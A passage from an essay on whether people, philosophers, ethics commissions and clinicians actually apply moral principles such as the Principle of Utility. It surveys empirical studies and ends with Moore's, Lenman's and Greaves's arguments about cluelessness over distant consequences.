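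Even if Greene is right about the two processes, someone who approves of the push need not have applied the Principle of Utility. She may only have compared the number of lives saved with the number lost. The principle also requires her to give everyone's welfare equal weight. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies that tested for this. People who were more willing to sacrifice one person tended to be more self-centred and more lenient about clear wrongs. As *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* explains, the researchers also measured willingness to give money to people in poor countries, refusal to favour compatriots over distant strangers, and identification with all of humanity. People who approved of the sacrifice scored no higher on these measures, and sometimes lower.

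*Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that people's answers depend heavily on whether those involved are foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives. It also points out that an egoist may reject the rule against killing as readily as a utilitarian does, for completely different reasons. Given these findings, it is a mistake to count every vote for the push as a vote for the Principle of Utility, although the findings concern averages and a few participants may have been thorough utilitarians.

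Refusals are ambiguous too. In the usual dilemmas, the utilitarian answer is always to act and always breaks a rule. Someone who refuses may respect the rule, or may just prefer not to get involved. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues separate these possibilities by writing each dilemma in four versions. A moral norm forbids the act in two of them and requires it in the other two, and in each pair the benefits are larger than the costs in one version and smaller in the other. The model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* describes, treats an answer as the result of three steps:

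1. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences.
2. If not, then with probability N she follows the norm.
3. If she does neither, then with probability I she does nothing, and otherwise she acts.

In the usual kind of dilemma, the probability of acting is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Suppose Anna's C is 0.2 and her N and I are both 0.5. Ben is insensitive to consequences and norms, so his C and N are both zero, but he mildly prefers doing nothing, with an I of 0.6. The table gives each person's probability of acting.

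| Version of the dilemma | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits larger | 40% | 40% |
| Norm forbids the act, benefits smaller | 20% | 40% |
| Norm requires the act, benefits larger | 80% | 40% |
| Norm requires the act, benefits smaller | 60% | 40% |

A standard trolley problem covers only the top row, where Anna and Ben look the same. The other versions show that Anna responds to both norms and consequences and that Ben responds to neither.

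*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used this model and found what its title states. This result fits badly with the idea that deliberation mainly leads people towards utilitarian answers. It also doesn't show that people reason as Kant proposed, because the norms in these dilemmas are ordinary rules about harming people and caring for them. Someone can follow such rules without ever asking whether she could will her maxim as a universal law. Similarly, a high value for C shows only that she responds to whether the benefits in a story outweigh the harms. She may never have asked which of all the acts open to her would produce the most welfare.

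Participants may also disagree with the researchers about which norm a story involves. According to *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, Gawronski and colleagues rechecked their six original scenarios and found that one, about an abduction, showed no effect of norms.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Some problems do lead people to ask something like Kant's question. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied what they call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it but very harmful if many do. In their main story, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, no harm is done, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

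In one version, nobody else is interested in the hook. In the other, everyone else would like to use it but has decided not to, out of concern for the fish. John would do no harm in either case. Yet 76% of participants found his act acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second. (These figures cover 608 people and include similar stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.)

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that using the hook was wrong. To test this, the researchers wrote two more versions in which all the others were interested but personally committed to traditional fishing. When the hook could not endanger the fish, 93% of participants accepted John's act, but when it could, only 51% did. The neighbours' attitudes were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference.

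Levine and colleagues' model compares two imaginary situations. In one, everybody feels bound not to use the hook. In the other, everybody who wants to use it feels free to do so. If U(n) is the total welfare when n people use the hook, and m is the number who would like to, the probability that someone will find John's act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(m)) + β)).

Here τ is how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning for or against the act. Suppose τ is 0.2, β is −1, and the lake is worth 10 units while it has fish and nothing afterwards, leaving aside the value of John's extra catch. If only John wants the hook, the two situations are equally good and the probability is 73%. If all 20 people want it, the difference is 10 units and the probability falls to 27%. The formula does not include the actual effect of John's fishing.

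Unlike Kant's test, the model takes into account how many people want to do something. An action is judged by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, not by what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one isn't wrong, because few people want to. Kant's borrower, by contrast, does not need to know how many others are short of money. The model also involves comparing consequences, whereas Kant looked for a contradiction in what the agent wills.

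The researchers tested that last difference with a story about John, who runs a tour boat. A new motor oil would raise his profits and the fishermen's, but if everyone used it, the fish would die. The fishermen would then suffer, while John's tours would still make money, so his plan would not defeat itself as the lying promise does. Participants still judged this case much as they had judged the one about the hook. When nobody else was interested in using the oil, 71% accepted John's act, compared with 42% when everybody was. A Kantian could still argue that John cannot rationally will such a law, or that he fails to respect the fishermen. But the participants seem to have been thinking about the welfare of everyone who used the lake, which is closer to Hooker's rule-consequentialism.

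Many participants did not reason in this way. Another study asked each participant about John six times, varying the number of interested people. Of the 350 participants in the analysis, 55% accepted his act every time and 18% rejected it every time. Only 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where enough people were interested to endanger the fish. Another 350 people had failed the check questions, so these percentages describe fairly careful readers who accepted the story. Levine and colleagues do not claim that such reasoning is the main way people make moral judgments, and people can see what is wrong with punching someone without imagining everyone doing it.

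Still, this is probably the best evidence that some people without philosophical training settle a question by applying a general test. When the researchers changed the imaginary result, people's verdicts changed too, as they should if people were applying such a test. Even children aged four to eleven showed a small effect of this kind when they heard a simpler story about taking stones from a path, although about four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer each time.

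A more recent theory, which Le Pargneux calls resource-rational contractualism, may explain why people reason from rules in one case, consequences in another and agreement in a third. According to the theory, all three are ways of approximating what everyone affected would agree to if they had time to negotiate. Following a rule takes little effort and works well in familiar situations. Weighing costs and benefits, or imagining the negotiation, takes more effort but can deal with new situations and exceptions. The daughter already has a rule about keeping promises. When that rule no longer settles what she should do, she might ask what her father would have agreed to if he had known he would develop dementia.

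The theory explains how one person can use several methods without being confused. But almost any judgment can look like an approximation of some agreement, so the theory needs to predict which method people will use.

### Tacit principles

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a view on which people make moral judgments much as they follow rules of grammar they cannot state. An unconscious "moral grammar" produces the judgment, and conscious reasoning comes only afterwards. If this view is right, asking people for their reasons cannot show that they lack a principle. Researchers would have to look at the pattern of their verdicts instead, but very different mental processes can produce the same pattern.

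People's verdicts nevertheless make it unlikely that they unconsciously apply certain principles. Most people care about how many others will suffer, but they also favour relatives and compatriots, and they distinguish between means and side effects when the number of deaths is the same. Someone who unconsciously applied the Principle of Utility would do neither. The Categorical Imperative fits somewhat better, because people often respond to how one person uses another and sometimes ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way. But when they ask this, they seem to compare consequences, and most participants in the lake studies showed no sign of asking it. So people respond to much of what matters under the two principles, but there is little sign that they derive their verdicts from either.

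Experiments of this kind cannot detect a principle that shaped a person's moral rules years earlier. Suppose a mother teaches her son never to lie because she has concluded, after much critical thinking of the sort Hare recommended, that honest people do more good. In an experiment twenty years later, he will appear to be following a simple rule. To detect the principle behind it, the researchers would need to know where the rule came from, which he may not know himself.

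The stories also state what will happen, so participants don't have to work out whether the trolley will stop or how many hooks the lake can stand. The experiments can therefore show whether people accept a verdict once the facts are clear, but not how often uncertainty about the facts keeps people from using a principle. The daughter has to guess how her father would cope in a care home, and she will have to live with the result. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that even within the experiments, people asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms, and readier to do nothing, than people asked what was acceptable.

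## How philosophers, ethics commissions and clinical ethicists decide

Most people who take part in experiments on moral judgment have probably never studied the Categorical Imperative or the Principle of Utility, so it isn't surprising that they don't apply them. Philosophers and professional ethicists are a better test because they know the theories and often have weeks to think about a question, and some have to defend their answers in print.

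### The National Commission

In 1974, the United States Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Two years earlier, newspapers had revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study them. There was also a public dispute about research on fetuses. Congress asked the Commission's eleven members to recommend rules for publicly funded experiments on people, especially young children, prisoners and other vulnerable groups. Five members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists.

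The best-known account of the Commission's work is *Equity and Principles* by Toulmin (1982), who spent several years with the Commission before he helped to revive casuistry. The members came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, although many onlookers had expected them to argue endlessly from incompatible principles. They never split into scientists and non-scientists. They managed this as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. For example, someone using this method might compare taking blood from a healthy five-year-old for research with taking it from an adult who has agreed, or from a child who needs the test.

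The members disagreed only about which principles justified the recommendations. The Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin thought the members were plainly surer of their recommendations than of these principles, so citing the principles could not make the recommendations more certain. He came to suspect that they cited principles mainly to connect the Commission's conclusions with their other beliefs.

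This agreement is good evidence against the application model. If the Catholics and the humanists had deduced their answers from different premises, they would have needed a lot of luck to keep arriving at the same detailed rules about consent. MacIntyre makes the same argument about moral agreement in general. But Toulmin was not a neutral witness, since he was arguing that lawyers and moralists rely too much on principles, and he did not report how often the members agreed.

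The choice of members also made agreement more likely. The government appointed them and had little reason to pick people whose views would make the job impossible. The theologian Paul Ramsey, for example, was not a member. He had argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that parents may not volunteer a child for research that won't benefit that child, but in 1977 the Commission recommended allowing some such research when the risk is small.

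At least one member did dissent on principle. In the Commission's 1975 report on fetal research, the law professor David Louisell rejected recommendations that would have allowed some experiments on fetuses whose mothers were about to have abortions, because he thought the recommendations sacrificed innocent life to a supposed social need. His principle seems to have affected his answer, as the application model requires, although he may have been certain about the case first.

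The members also had more in common than their religious and philosophical differences suggest. They all accepted that research normally needs the subject's consent, a rule that American judges had stated in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. The Commission also published three principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979): respect for persons, beneficence and justice. So Catholics and humanists could agree on mid-level principles, and they may have been applying these when they agreed about cases. The dates only partly support this explanation. The members discussed their principles at a retreat in 1976, after they had reported on fetal research, and finished their reports on prisoners and children before publishing the final text, so the principles and the recommendations probably developed together.

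Even if the members agreed without a theory, they may have agreed on the wrong answers. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If they judge independently and all give the same answer, it is right about 99% of the time. If they all repeat what the same teacher told them, it is right only 60% of the time. The commissioners were somewhere in between, because they had different beliefs but had spent years talking to one another. And if everyone shares a prejudice that makes each of them wrong more often than right, a unanimous answer is probably wrong.

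Toulmin saw the reverse of the Commission's experience in the American debate about abortion. He complained that once people set an absolute right to life against an absolute right to choose, they could only end in deadlock. But the disagreement may have come before the principles, since people who already disagree bitterly look for a principle to defend their side and have less need to announce one when they agree about a case. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the deadlock the principles caused.

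### What philosophers think about trolleys

Philosophers have the most practice in applying moral theories. About 1,800 of them took part in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which included questions about which normative theory they accept and what someone ought to do in two trolley cases. David Bourget and David Chalmers reported the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023).

| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
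|---|---|
| Which normative theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should one divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |

Deontology covers Kant's theory and other theories according to which some duties do not depend on consequences. Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character is like. Respondents could accept more than one theory. The respondents not counted in the trolley figures were undecided or gave another answer.

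Twice as many philosophers would divert the trolley as accept consequentialism, so at least half of those who would divert it must have some other reason. Many of them presumably think that the one death is an acceptable side effect. In the footbridge case, even if every philosopher who would push were a consequentialist, nearly a third of consequentialists would not have chosen that answer. This fraction is rough because not everyone answered every question. Some of these consequentialists may follow Hooker in judging acts by rules, others may doubt that pushing anyone would stop a trolley, and some probably just find the push too awful to endorse.

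None of this shows whether a philosopher's theory or her verdict came first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied that question in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving the same cases, in different orders, to several hundred philosophers and to comparison groups of other academics and non-academics. People who read the footbridge case first are more likely to judge diverting the trolley as harshly as pushing the man off the bridge. The order of the cases shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.

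The researchers then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. The order in which philosophers had read the cases substantially affected which principles they endorsed, although most must have met these principles many times before. Philosophers who had just judged two cases alike apparently became less willing to accept a principle that distinguishes them, which is the reverse of using a principle to decide cases.

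Someone who consistently applied the Principle of Utility would have given the same verdicts whichever order the cases came in, so the philosophers whose verdicts shifted were not doing that. More time to think doesn't seem to reduce the effect of order. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before they answered. The order still mattered just as much, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said that they had held a stable opinion beforehand. These effects are averages, so a minority may still apply a theory with complete consistency.

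### How ethicists behave

A philosopher might use a theory to decide what is right and then do something else. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), which compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked the professors about eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against records of their behavior.

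Eating meat produced the clearest gap between opinion and behaviour.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought that regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat recently. They did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight issues.

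BioEdge's *Are bioethicists bioethical?* describes an earlier study in which two philosophers used chocolate to persuade 277 people at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association to fill in a questionnaire. Most respondents thought that ethicists behave no better than anyone else, although the ethicists themselves were more optimistic.

Theories may still influence what ethicists believe, despite these results. Ethicists' opinions about meat could be evidence that arguments like Singer's persuade people who study them, although people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists. But ethicists who accept that eating meat is wrong evidently often eat it anyway.

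### Bioethicists and their theories

The best evidence that experts do use moral theories comes from a survey of bioethicists in the United States. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 824 bioethicists, 48% of those contacted, and finds that their normative commitments predict their views on particular issues. A second paper from the survey, *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, reports the same kind of link for questions about experiments on people.

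The approaches in the survey included consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, the ethics of care, feminist ethics and the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress (Cranston 2024, *At the Table or On the Menu*). Samuel Reis-Dennis points out in a reply listed on PhilArchive that deontology had the least support among the major approaches. Many of the bioethicists who quote Kant's formula of humanity therefore probably don't accept a theory like his.

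Lee (2024), in *What and For Whom Is Bioethics?*, takes the survey to show the "profound impact" of normative frameworks on professional opinion. If Lee is right, many bioethicists may derive at least some of their verdicts from a theory. But theories and verdicts can be linked for other reasons. A student who is already sure that dying patients may choose when to die might prefer Mill to Kant for that reason. Something else, such as religion, may also influence both a person's choice of theory and their verdicts.

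Bioethicists' verdicts are strongly associated with their religious beliefs. In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare an American survey of bioethicists with their own survey of 200 researchers in bioethics and related fields. In their own survey, 60.5% of theists and 10% of atheists disagreed that abortion is morally permissible. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75% and 3.7%.

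A made-up example shows how religion could produce the link by itself. Suppose half of 200 bioethicists are religious. Of the religious ones, 60 are deontologists and 40 consequentialists, and of the others, 20 are deontologists and 80 consequentialists. Whatever their theory, 75% of the religious bioethicists and 5% of the others oppose euthanasia.

| Opposed to euthanasia | Deontologists | Consequentialists |
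|---|---|---|
| Religious | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 |
| Not religious | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| All | 46 of 80 (58%) | 34 of 120 (28%) |

If deontologists were twice as likely as consequentialists to oppose euthanasia, religion might explain both their theory and their verdict, even if nobody used the theory to reach the verdict. A researcher could rule out this explanation by comparing people of the same religion, but it would be harder to rule out that people chose their theory because they liked its verdicts. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research* found that bioethicists' views were also associated with their gender and academic discipline, though nobody deduces the ethics of drug trials from either.

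To show that bioethicists derive their verdicts from theories, researchers would need something closer to the fishing-hook experiments, in which people's verdicts changed when the imagined result changed. They could question bioethicists before and after they adopt a theory, or find a case where a theory implies an unexpected verdict and see whether its supporters accept it. The survey shows only that theories and verdicts are correlated, not how much of the correlation comes from reasoning. Some of it probably does, since some bioethicists have spent their careers working out what one theory implies.

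The survey also found a lot of agreement between people who hold different theories. In it, 87% thought abortion permissible, and the most widely shared view was that a clinician may not give life-saving care to a competent adult who has refused it. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 95% thought that patients should be free to refuse treatment that would help them. A deontologist can defend this freedom by appealing to the patient's dignity, and a consequentialist by pointing out that people usually know what is good for them and would avoid hospitals that treated them by force. So people could have derived their shared view from either theory, but their agreement doesn't show that they did, since shared professional training would explain it just as well.

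On some questions, bioethicists seem to reject what the Principle of Utility suggests. Benjamin Gregg, in another reply listed on PhilArchive, notes that they generally support preventing death at any age, while the public is readier to favour younger patients. Bioethicists take this view even though saving a twenty-year-old usually produces many more years of welfare than saving a ninety-year-old. They also mostly oppose paying people for their organs, although payment might save patients who would otherwise die waiting for a kidney. A utilitarian could also oppose payment if he expected it to harm poor donors or discourage unpaid donation.

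Bioethicists trade welfare between species. Respondents to the American survey said how many chimpanzee deaths, up to a maximum of 1,000, would be acceptable to prevent one expected human death, and the median answer was 14. That figure looks like a compromise between caring about chimpanzees and caring more about people, though someone might also reach it by estimating how much welfare each death destroys.

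*The use of empirical research in bioethics*, a survey of 200 bioethics researchers in twelve European countries, gives another reason to doubt that most of them follow the application model. Of those surveyed, 78% thought empirical research was valuable for normative analysis, but only 28.5% thought there was a clear method for integrating its findings into that analysis. The application model would be such a method, so most of these researchers either don't use it or don't consider it clear.

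The American sample is also unusual in that 87% of the respondents described themselves as liberal, compared with a quarter of Americans. Cranston, writing for an association of Christian doctors, objects that such people should not be regarded as neutral experts, and quotes the researchers' own warning that consensus on an issue does not mean it is rightly settled. The researchers also drew their sample mainly from universities. *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (Schonfeld, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 32,000 people do ethics work in American hospitals, and very little is known about what they think.

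### Ethics consultants

Many hospitals have an ethics consultant whom staff or relatives can call when they can't agree about a patient's care. A consultant has to help with one patient, usually soon, whereas a commission writes rules for thousands of people. According to a post on a BMJ blog, the dominant way of teaching and practising clinical ethics is to apply mid-level theories, such as the four principles, to clinical cases.

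*Reflecting on Principlism: Explaining, But Not Guiding, Clinical Ethics Analysis* (2026) is a tribute to Tom Beauchamp by clinical ethicists who admire his influence but say they rarely analyse ethical issues the way his method suggests, either in the clinic or in their own research. They find the four principles more useful for explaining an analysis than for carrying it out. These are a few people's impressions of their own work, though, and people can be wrong about how they think.

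An alternative, the four-box method, sorts the facts of a case under four headings: the medical situation, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and the wider context. Suppose the father with dementia is in hospital and has almost stopped eating, and his children disagree about a feeding tube. The consultant would ask what the doctors expect a tube to achieve, whether he ever said what he would want, what his days are like now, and who would look after him afterwards. If the doctors think a tube would not help him live longer or more comfortably, and he once said he would hate it, his children may agree to do without it. They need not decide whether autonomy outweighs beneficence, because both count against the tube. The method helps much less if he would have hated the tube but it would give him two more good years.

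Consultants also disagree about whether they should decide anything. In *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, an episode of a podcast by two of the survey's researchers, Pierson and Gibert, the bioethicist Emily Largent explained that consultants often start from the premise that they should lay out options and not tell people what they ought to do. Her hosts found pure neutrality implausible and thought a consultant should sometimes rule out a bad option, such as putting a patient on a ventilator over his objections. A consultant needs a reason for calling such an option bad, but the patient's refusal is usually enough.

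### Clinicians

There is some evidence that doctors and scientists think in terms of the four principles. For *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* (2007), Ebbesen and Pedersen interviewed four Danish cancer doctors, four biologists at a public university and four at a drug company, and concluded that all four principles are reflected in the interviewees' daily work. The doctors and the company's biologists wanted to help the sick, which the researchers classified as beneficence. Both groups also had a partly utilitarian idea of justice.

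But a researcher can find a principle in what people say even if they never used it to decide anything. Almost anyone who treats cancer wants to help the sick, whether or not she has studied ethics. The researchers had also designed the interviews to help people reconcile their principles with their judgments, which may have made the respondents sound more systematic than they are at work. The university biologists did not normally discuss ethics at work.

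*Exploring perspectives of Scottish medical students* (2025) asked students about a bill to allow assisted dying and let them explain their views in their own words. The questionnaire did not mention the four principles of medical ethics, but the students appealed to them 771 times. Autonomy accounted for 37% of these appeals, mostly from supporters of assisted dying, and avoiding harm for 34%, more often from opponents. Students on both sides appealed to beneficence and justice.

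So the students had learned a vocabulary from the four principles, and many clearly found it natural. It is much less clear that they learned a method for reaching an answer. A student who already supports assisted dying can cite autonomy and an opponent can cite harm, and neither has to say why her principle should outweigh the other. Some may have weighed the principles carefully and reached different conclusions, but a short written answer would look the same either way.

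Experienced clinicians seem to use even less of this language. *Revitalizing Health Care Ethics* (2025), by Stephen Scher and Kasia Kozlowska, starts from a puzzle that two senior doctors described. They dealt with ethical problems on the spot every day, but when they took a typical one to their hospital's bioethicist, he warned that solving it properly would take him days or even weeks.

In *Clinical Health Care Ethics*, Scher attributes the difference to experience. A senior doctor may have seen versions of the same problem hundreds of times, so she notices the important facts quickly and knows which small differences matter. She asks how much information a patient needs and how much he can take in, and may never use the words "autonomy" or "consent". Scher thinks ethicists should learn to answer such questions in the doctors' language. He describes a psychotherapist whose team asked for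 an ethics consultation about a difficult patient and found that the consultant never addressed their concerns.

This sounds like casuistry done quickly, with a career's worth of clear cases to compare. It also fits Mill's view that people rely on what experience has already taught them, so a utilitarian need not object. But long experience can make a doctor confident about moral decisions without making her right, because she may never find out whether she was right to keep something from a patient, whereas she finds out fairly soon whether a drug has worked.

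Quick moral judgements can go badly wrong, as doctors' attitudes to telling patients that they have cancer show. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital for *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), about 90% preferred not to tell, and many cited their clinical experience. Most of them could have decided what to tell a patient within moments. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked American doctors similar questions for *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), 97% preferred to tell. By then, better treatments had given doctors more hopeful news and patients had begun to demand the truth, so it is hard to say how much moral argument contributed to the change.

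## Whether anyone can work out what the Principle of Utility requires

Suppose the daughter who promised never to put her father in a care home tries to decide by scoring everyone's welfare over the next two years. If her father stays at home, he gains 40 units and the household loses 50. If he moves, he gains 20 if he settles in and loses 60 if he doesn't, and the household's welfare doesn't change either way.

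Home care then comes to −10 in total. If p is the chance that he settles, the expected total for the care home is 20p − 60(1 − p), or 80p − 60, which is higher than −10 when p is above 62.5%. So to maximise expected welfare, she should move him if she puts the chance at 70% and keep him at home if she puts it at 55%. The table shows how the threshold changes when she alters one of her other figures.

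| Figures | Moving him is better if his chance of settling is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 62.5% |
| The household loses 60, not 50 | 50% |
| He loses 100, not 60, if he doesn't settle | 75% |
| A unit of his welfare is worth two of the household's | about 94% |
| A unit of his welfare is worth half of one of the household's | 0% |

She doesn't know the probability. Staff may be able to tell her how many residents settle, but her father may be more frightened of strangers than most residents are. A reasonable estimate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. A trial stay could narrow the range, although she might learn little from two confused weeks about how he would feel after six months.

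She also has no reliable way to measure welfare. She might put the household's loss at 50 after a quiet weekend and at 60 after a bad night. If her father has a 55% chance of settling, that difference reverses the verdict.

Comparing one person's welfare with another's is harder still, and the last two rows show how much depends on it. At one rate of exchange, she should move him only if he is almost certain to settle. At the other, she should move him if there is any chance at all. Nobody has lived through both his fear and her exhaustion, so it is hard to see what experience could tell her the right rate. (Health economists avoid this problem by agreeing to count a year in full health the same for everyone.)

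Mill's swimmer has none of these difficulties, because any reasonable estimates favour the rescue. The daughter can still learn from the calculation that it is worth some effort to find out whether her father would settle. But people mostly look for a method when a decision is close, and small errors can then change the answer.

### Moore's assumption about the far future

The daughter has compared only two acts over two years, while the Principle of Utility covers every act open to her and all the consequences of each. G. E. Moore took this requirement literally in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He defined a duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. Moore denied that pleasure is the only good, but his argument applies equally to total welfare:

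1. To know that an act is her duty, a person must know all its effects throughout an infinite future and how valuable they are.
2. She must know the same about every alternative, including those that have never occurred to her.
3. Nobody knows this, so "we never have any reason to suppose that an action is our duty".
4. She may still be able to tell which of the few acts she has thought of will probably have better effects in the near future.
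5. This makes that act probably better overall only if its later effects are unlikely to reverse the balance.

Moore admitted that nobody had justified the assumption in the last step. He suggested that the effects of an act might spread out until they make only negligible differences, so that in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". Without a proof of this kind, he thought, we have no rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong.

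Moore thought that if we grant the assumption, we can defend many familiar rules. Without a rule against murder, people would waste time and energy protecting themselves, and a rule of keeping promises lets people cooperate. Such rules help preserve civilised society, which we need for almost anything else that might be good. Moore concluded that an individual should always keep a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised, even though breaking it would sometimes be better.

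His main reason was that people cannot reliably recognise the exceptions. Suppose someone considers breaking 1,000 promises, breaking them would do more good in 50 cases, and she judges each case correctly 80% of the time. She will spot 40 of the 50 real exceptions, but she will also mistake 190 of the other 950 cases for exceptions, so she will be right in only 40 of the 230 cases she picks out, or about 17%. Unless the real exceptions matter far more than the other cases, she would do better to keep all her promises. Moore shared Hare's worry about self-serving judgment and added that other people may follow her example and break promises they should keep.

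This is a good argument for keeping ordinary promises, but it depends on exceptions being rare. If half of all promises like the daughter's are better broken, the same person would be right 80% of the time when she thought she had found an exception. The daughter's promise also conflicts with another useful rule, that parents should protect their children from harm. Where no established rule settles the matter, Moore told people to consider directly how good and how likely the possible effects are, so the daughter would have to return to her table. He also advised people to prefer goods that are near in time and that concern people they care about.

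### Why distant effects neither fade nor cancel

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that our ignorance of the future refutes consequentialism, the family of theories to which the Principle of Utility belongs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) set out his reasoning. Killing someone, saving a life and having a child directly affect which people will exist, and countless trivial acts do so indirectly. The people who come to exist then act in turn, so the consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether an act was right, and we could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we can tell that, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

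In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) explains how trivial acts come to matter so much. If she stops to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point on their way home at a different time. They delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then a consequence of her helping the old lady. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects do not fade in the way Moore hoped they would.

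Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that an act's unforeseeable good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. Someone who repeatedly steps forward or back at random will retrace many of her steps, but her typical distance from the start still grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose an act has a foreseeable gain of 10 units and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each independently as likely to add one unit as to subtract one. Each effect has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100.

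The act has better consequences than its alternative if the unforeseeable effects add up to more than −10, which is a tenth of a standard deviation below zero. The chance of this is about 54%. With a million such effects, the standard deviation is 1,000 and the chance falls to 50.4%.

A total of 100 is ten times the foreseeable gain, even though it is only 1% of 10,000. The idea that the effects cancel is tempting because they do cancel as a proportion of their number. Greaves concludes that we are never justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another.

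### Expected consequences

A utilitarian can answer that people should maximise expected welfare, which is the average of the possible totals of welfare, weighted by their probabilities. Each of the 10,000 unforeseeable effects has an expected value of zero, so the act's expected value is still +10, however many there are. The act may be only slightly more likely than not to turn out better than the alternative, but there is no reason to choose the alternative. The act with the highest expected value need not be likely to turn out best. For example, a 10% chance of saving a million people has a higher expected value than saving one person for certain, although it will probably save nobody.

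This reply needs a reason for treating the good and bad possibilities as equally likely. Greaves points out that helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but refusing to help her might do so in the same way. We have no evidence favoring either possibility, so according to the principle of indifference we should be equally confident in both, and they cancel out when we compare helping with refusing.

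Lenman and many others reject that principle because it can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, you might give it a 50% chance of being red, since it is either red or not. But you might also list ten colours and give red a 10% chance. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks we need some version of it. Doctors interpret medical trials using statistical methods that often start from something similar. Nobody has yet stated the principle's limits, but she thinks we can recognise some cases where it applies. It would be odd, for example, to be 90% confident that helping an old lady will lead to a dictator.

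Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, usefully corrects Greaves's claim that every unforeseeable effect is equally likely whether or not one helps the old lady. Helping her does change the probability of some later events, such as the helper falling in love with her son. Greaves needs only the weaker claim that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better than those of the other.

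Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, also thinks Lenman is too pessimistic. She argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can recommend strategies based on them. The random walk shows how this could work. One act with an expected gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 100 has a 54% chance of doing better than its alternative. A hundred independent acts of this kind have a total expected gain of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000, which raises the chance to 84%. For 10,000 acts, the total expected gain is ten standard deviations above zero, and the chance is nearly 100%.

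This is some help to a society choosing a general rule about helping strangers, but only if the unforeseeable effects average zero. If each act also does a hidden harm of 20, repeating it 10,000 times makes an overall loss almost certain.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness, and thinks they pose no problem for anyone who goes by expected consequences. She is more worried by complex cluelessness, which has three conditions:

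1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another.
2. We have other reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

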